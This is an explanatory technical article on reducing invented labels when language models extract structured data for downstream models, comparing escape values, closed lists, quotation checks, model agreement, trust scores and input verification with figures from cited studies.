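A team can reduce invented labels when it writes the schema or prompt, after the model answers, and just before the table enters a downstream model. Most remedies work by rejecting labels, so they also reject some true ones. Few studies count both the invented labels removed and the true ones lost.

### Escape values and closed lists

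Allowing a model to return an escape value such as null can prevent unsupported labels. It did so for GPT-5.5 in Usman's tests, but most of the open-weight models didn't use it. The test inputs contained no answer, so the results don't show how many true labels are lost when null is allowed. A team can measure this by running the same prompt with and without the null option on documents that do contain the answer, then counting the correct values that become null.

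Null should not also be used when no label on the list fits. A separate "other" entry with a text field would preserve a setting such as the village fete even if the list lacked "public event", and would show the team which categories are missing.

Software that enforces a closed list of labels blocks every label outside the list, but few of the labels in the eBay and Kamen tests were outside it.

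Restricting the model to a fixed list of labels can also make invented labels harder to find. Suppose a model reads 100 reports that give no severity. It leaves 80 blank and enters "mild" for 12 and "self-limiting" for eight. A check against the list finds the eight, so the team learns that the model is guessing. If the software blocks "self-limiting" and the model enters "mild" instead, the table has 20 unsupported labels and the check finds none of them. Leaving the field open for a trial batch would let the team see that the model is guessing.

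### What can the prompt do?

Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract tumour characteristics from the Russian records of 7,756 breast cancer patients. To discourage invented values, they gave the model examples for every field, both positive ("grade 2" becomes G2) and negative (what the model should not extract). The model agreed with oncologists on 88% of the tumour grades the researchers compared, but they did not try a prompt without the examples, so we can't tell how much the examples helped.

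Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples in *ConstructCIE*. Their models copied out the passages in US construction accident reports that described each cause, such as faulty equipment or poor training. A passage counted as correct if it contained all the keywords of the reference passage. With Qwen3.5 27B, F1 rose from 42.9% without examples to 70.5% with five and 76.3% with thirty. The gain could come from fewer inventions, fewer omissions or both.

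They also compared having the model extract all the causes in one answer with having it handle each cause separately, first deciding whether the report mentioned it. Hallucinations here are passages that do not appear in the report.

| Model | Hallucinations as a share of errors, separately | Hallucinations as a share of errors, together | F1, separately | F1, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.4% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 51.3% |
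| Llama 3.2 11B | 36.0% | 19.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.0% | 14.9% | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.2% | 3.7% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.0% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

The smallest model did much better on both measures when asked for everything together. The two Qwen models rarely hallucinated either way, and their F1 was higher when they were asked about each cause separately. Asking for fields together is therefore worth trying with a small model, but it doesn't help every model.

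The hallucination columns give shares of errors, so they don't show how often each model hallucinated. They may also include some true answers, because a passage the model reworded would not appear in the report either.

### Can mapping rescue a label that is off the list?

A program can replace a stray label with the closest permitted one. One way is to convert each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pick the permitted label with the most similar embedding. eBay's system maps some stray topics by similarity of meaning, but Kasliwal and Singh don't report how often the mapped topic is right.

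Mapping can turn an invention into a valid entry, as these examples from the outbreak schema show:

| In the report | Model's label | Closest permitted label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a village fete" | village fete | public event | correct label recovered |
| nothing on severity | self-limiting | mild | unsupported label |
| "children" | toddler | child under 5 | over-specific label |

The program compares labels with each other without using the report, so it treats all three cases alike. A check against the list would have flagged "self-limiting" and "toddler" before mapping, but both pass afterwards. Requiring a high similarity score would not help, because self-limiting illnesses are usually mild.

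Discarding every stray label would remove both invented labels but also lose the fete. It is better to check the original label against the document first, and map it only if the document supports it. Keeping the original label in a second column lets a reviewer find the mapped entries later.

### Does a quotation prove the label?

Another remedy is to require evidence for each label:

1. The model returns every label with a passage from the document.
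2. A program searches the document for the passage and rejects the label if it isn't there.
3. A person or a second model judges whether the passage supports the label.

The search takes little compute and catches made-up evidence. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (Kazemi, Saad and colleagues, 2026) used it on three models that judged values another model had extracted from European companies' sustainability reports. A verdict counted only if it cited real evidence and quoted it accurately, and 21 of the 135 verdicts failed this test.

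A model can invent a label and still back it with a genuine quotation. It could cite "vomiting and diarrhoea" as evidence for "mild", or "thirty-four children" as evidence for "child under 5". Both passages are in the outbreak report, but neither is enough to determine the label.

Such errors can be common. In the construction accident reports, when Qwen3.5 27B handled each cause separately, 52.5% of its errors were passages copied from the report that matched nothing the annotators had marked. Another 17.6% were correct passages under the wrong cause. Searching the report for the extracted text would have missed both kinds of error, because the passages do appear there. It would have caught only the hallucinations, which made up 2.0% of the model's errors.

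The third step is therefore essential. The reviewer can apply the earlier test for a fair inference. The label "mild" fails that test because it could be false even if the passage is true.

A strict quotation rule also loses true labels. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the evidence for a cause may be spread over several sentences, so that no single passage supports it. In a scanned document, a misread letter can make the search for a quotation fail. Allowing several passages per label and ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation would recover some of these labels, but a team would need to count those still lost in its own documents.

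### What does agreement between models show?

A team can have several models extract the same field independently and accept the value when the models agree. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar Pro and GPT-5.2 extract 22 fields from 91 articles about AI for brain scans, then compared the most common answer with an expert's. The table counts an answer as right if it has the same meaning as the expert's. The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages.

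| Agreement | Fields | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 910 | 867 | 43 |
| Three of four | 330 | 240 | 90 |
| Two, with the others each different | 321 | 231 | 90 |
| No single most common answer | 433 | – | – |

Accepting only unanimous answers gives a table in which 4.7% of the entries are wrong. But compared with accepting the most common answer, it discards 471 correct values along with 180 wrong ones. If the articles give a value for all 651 of these fields, leaving them blank is better only when a wrong entry does more than 3.6 times as much harm as an omission (651 ÷ 180).

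A reviewer can recover most of these values. Even in the 433 fields with no most common answer, one of the models had given the right one 92.6% of the time, so the reviewer often only has to choose among the models' answers. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that a team would save about 59% of the work of a full manual review by accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agreed and fully reviewing the rest. They assume that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one.

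Agreement was far less informative for difficult fields. Under a stricter standard that required matching wording, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple fields, 73.2% for moderately complex ones and 38.1% for the most complex (based on only 21 answers). The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts, which suggests they shared some errors, although differences in how the experts wrote their labels explain part of the gap.

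Shared errors matter especially for invented labels. If "mild" is the most typical severity for an outbreak, four models may all guess it. The study did not measure this, because the reference had no fields marked "not reported" that models could wrongly fill.

Repeated runs of one model are even weaker evidence. Kazemi and colleagues ran the same model with 16 settings that varied how much of each sustainability report it received. They treated a value as disclosed if at least half of the runs returned an answer. Their model judges examined 15 such cases and reached a verdict on 12. In eight of those 12, they found that the report did not disclose the value. The sample is small and the judges saw only selected passages, but the result shows that a model can repeat an unsupported answer under many settings.

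### Trust scores for each field

A second model can score the fields of a single extraction, which avoids having to compare several. Goh and Mueller (2026) describe such a method, developed at the software company Cleanlab, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. The scoring model receives the document, the schema and the finished record, and answers five differently worded requests. For some, it scores the whole record or each field. For others, it lists the fields that look doubtful, and the software scores those fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9. A field's final score is the average of these scores.

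In one example, a model reads an invoice dated 12 February 2024 and enters 31 February. The method gives that field a score of 0.03 and the correct company name a score of 0.99. Across four sets of documents and five models, the method ranked wrong fields below right ones more reliably than a single request to a model judge did.

Goh and Mueller intend the scores to direct human reviewers, which is safer than using them to delete labels automatically. The study doesn't report how many true labels a given threshold would remove, so the detection rates in this example are made up. Suppose a model fills 1,000 fields and gets 95% right, close to GPT-5's accuracy on their financial texts, and a score threshold flags 80% of the wrong fields and 10% of the right ones. Deleting every flagged label would remove 40 false labels and 95 true ones. A reviewer who reads the 135 flagged fields can correct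 the 40 and keep the 95.

### A measured trade-off in image descriptions

The clearest counts of inventions removed and true details lost come from image descriptions. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) made models check each object as they described a photograph. When a model first mentions a bowl, for example, the software separately prompts it with "Is there a bowl in this image?" The software combines the model's probability of "yes" with a risk score based on the model's internal activity. If the mention is among the riskiest, the software deletes it, bans the word and has the model continue from there.

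A separate question works because models often answer correctly about objects they had wrongly included in their output. When asked whether the objects they had hallucinated were present, they answered "no" for between 44% and 62% of them. They still answered "yes" for the rest, so the method needs the second score.

Wang and Lai tested several levels of strictness. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, on 500 photographs, leaving out words that the scoring program miscounts, such as the colour orange. The last three columns add a cost for each setting:

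cost = W × hallucinated objects + E × real objects lost

W is the harm from a wrong entry and E the harm from an omission, as in the earlier rule for filling a field. The loss is how many fewer real objects are mentioned.

| Mentions the software aims to refuse | Hallucinated objects | Real objects | Cost if W = 5, E = 1 | Cost if W = 1, E = 1 | Cost if W = 1, E = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 422 | 1,232 | 2,110 | 422 | 422 |
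| 20% | 177 | 1,198 | 919 | 211 | 347 |
| 30% | 86 | 1,103 | 559 | 215 | 731 |
| 40% | 29 | 970 | 407 | 291 | 1,339 |
| 50% | 13 | 826 | 471 | 419 | 2,043 |

The mildest setting removes 58% of the hallucinated objects and 2.8% of the real ones, and it lowers the estimated harm under all three assumptions. Each further step removes fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones. The step from 40% to 50% removes 16 hallucinated objects and 144 real ones, so it is worthwhile only if a hallucinated object does more than nine times as much harm as an omitted one.

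The newer Qwen3-VL 8B gave a similar result. At the 20% setting, it mentioned 79% fewer hallucinated objects and 3.2% fewer real ones. At 35%, the reductions were 96% and 15%. A fixed setting removes more real objects when the model hallucinates less, so a team that switches to a better model should choose the setting again.

The method also needs to check a wide enough vocabulary. In a separate test on 500 images with Qwen3-VL 8B, checking only the objects on the benchmark's official list removed all the hallucinated objects on that list. But the model replaced some of them with hallucinated objects outside the list, which rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much larger vocabulary reduced the total number of hallucinated objects from 312 to 9, but it also reduced the number of real objects by 24%.

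Models can also mention a banned object under another spelling. After the software banned "bowl", LLaVA wrote "bowel". In Wang and Lai's development tests, adding a table of synonyms and misspellings cut the number of captions that mentioned a banned object again from 49 to 5.

These rates may not apply to extraction, because a model has fewer places to put an invented label in a table than in a caption. But if a schema restricts the severity field and leaves a free-text "notes" field beside it, the model could put an invented severity in the notes instead.

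### Checking the table before the simulation runs

Neykova and Groen (2025), in *Model input verification of large scale simulations*, present FabGuard, a set of tools that tests input files against rules before a simulation uses them. One of their examples is Flee, which simulates how people move during a conflict. The rules can cover:

- a single column, such as a list of permitted location types;
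- several columns, such as a requirement that every conflict zone has a population above zero;
- several files, such as a requirement that any country with a closed border also appears in the file of locations.

Such rules catch labels outside the schema and some unsupported labels that contradict other data. In the earlier evacuation example, a rule requiring a documented capacity for every vehicle class would have stopped the simulation. The rule would not have revealed that the residents' forms never mentioned mobility, because FabGuard doesn't read the original documents.

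A faulty rule can reject true data. When Neykova and Groen asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to infer rules from Flee's input files, it found 22 of the developers' 23 rules, but some of its lists were incomplete. Its list of location types omitted "marker" and "idpcamp" (a camp for displaced people), probably because the sample files didn't include them. A program that enforced the list would have rejected every location of either type.

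Rules written by people can be wrong too. Flee's developers originally required every conflict zone to have a population above zero, until real data showed that everyone had left some of them. Neykova and Groen warn against cleaning data to fit a model's assumptions. Someone should read the source document before deleting an entry that fails a check.

Another form of cleaning is to delete incomplete records. Meretukov and colleagues kept only patients with an entry in all five main tumour fields, which reduced the data from 7,756 patients to 2,347 and discarded many true values in the excluded records' other fields. This kind of filter also selects for invented values, because a record with one missing value passes if the model invents that value.

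### Scoring the two errors separately

A team can choose the wrong remedy if its score rewards invented labels or hides them among correct blanks. The simplest example is the fill rate, the share of fields with an entry. As Kazemi and colleagues gave their model more of each sustainability report, the share of questions with a usable answer rose from 48.7% to 73.2%, but they warn that this measure counts a confident wrong answer as complete. The language models they used as judges agreed on a verdict for 25 answers from the recommended setting. They judged six correct, three partly correct and ten incorrect, and could not verify the other six.

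Overall agreement can mislead in the opposite way. In a sample of 366 breast cancer patients, Claude and the oncologists agreed on the date a tumour returned in the same place for 94.8% of patients. Neither had entered a date for 346 of them, which leaves about one match among the other 20. For 16 of those 20, only one side had entered a date, and the published figures don't show how many of these were the model's inventions and how many were its omissions.

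Counting each type of error separately avoids both problems, and the cost formula can then combine the counts. The two hypothetical models have the same F1, but model X omitted 15 severities and model Y invented 20.

| Costs | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| W = 5, E = 1 | 15 | 100 |
| W = 1, E = 1 | 15 | 20 |
| W = 1, E = 5 | 75 | 20 |

Y is better when an invention does less than three quarters as much harm as an omission. A wrong value should also count at W, because it too puts a false entry in the table. If the harms differ between fields, the team can do the calculation for each field and add up the results.

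### Sensitivity runs

Some doubtful labels will remain after every check. To see whether they affect the decision, the team can run the downstream model with the labels as they stand, then with the doubtful ones left blank, and then with the doubtful ones set to their most and least favourable values. If every run leads to the same decision, the team can stop checking.

Software such as EasyVVUQ and Uncertainpy, which Neykova and Groen list among tools for this work, can automate runs over many input values. But varying the numbers doesn't test whether a category such as the special vehicles should exist. The team has to test that itself by adding a run that merges each doubtful class into a broader one.

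### A procedure for a team

1. For each important field, estimate how much harm a wrong entry and an omission would do to the decision that the table will inform.
2. Put null, "other" and at least one broad category on each closed list. Run a trial batch with the field open, read the labels that fall outside the list, and then close it.
3. Require one or more quotations for each label. With a small model, compare asking for all fields together with asking for them separately.
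4. Check 100 random filled cells and 100 random blank ones in each important field against the documents. If 10% of the filled cells turn out to be inventions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Multiply the two error shares by the numbers of filled and blank cells to estimate how many of each error the table contains.
5. Choose the model, prompt and threshold with the lowest total cost.
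6. Send labels to a reviewer if they lack a supporting quotation, have a low trust score or divide the models. Delete them automatically only if the costs from step 1 justify losing the true ones among them.
7. Record which entries a program mapped and which ones a person changed, and keep the original labels.
8. Test the table against the simulation's rules, and return to the document whenever an entry fails.
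9. Run the downstream model with the doubtful labels kept, blanked and merged into broader classes. If the decision changes, check the documents behind those labels first.
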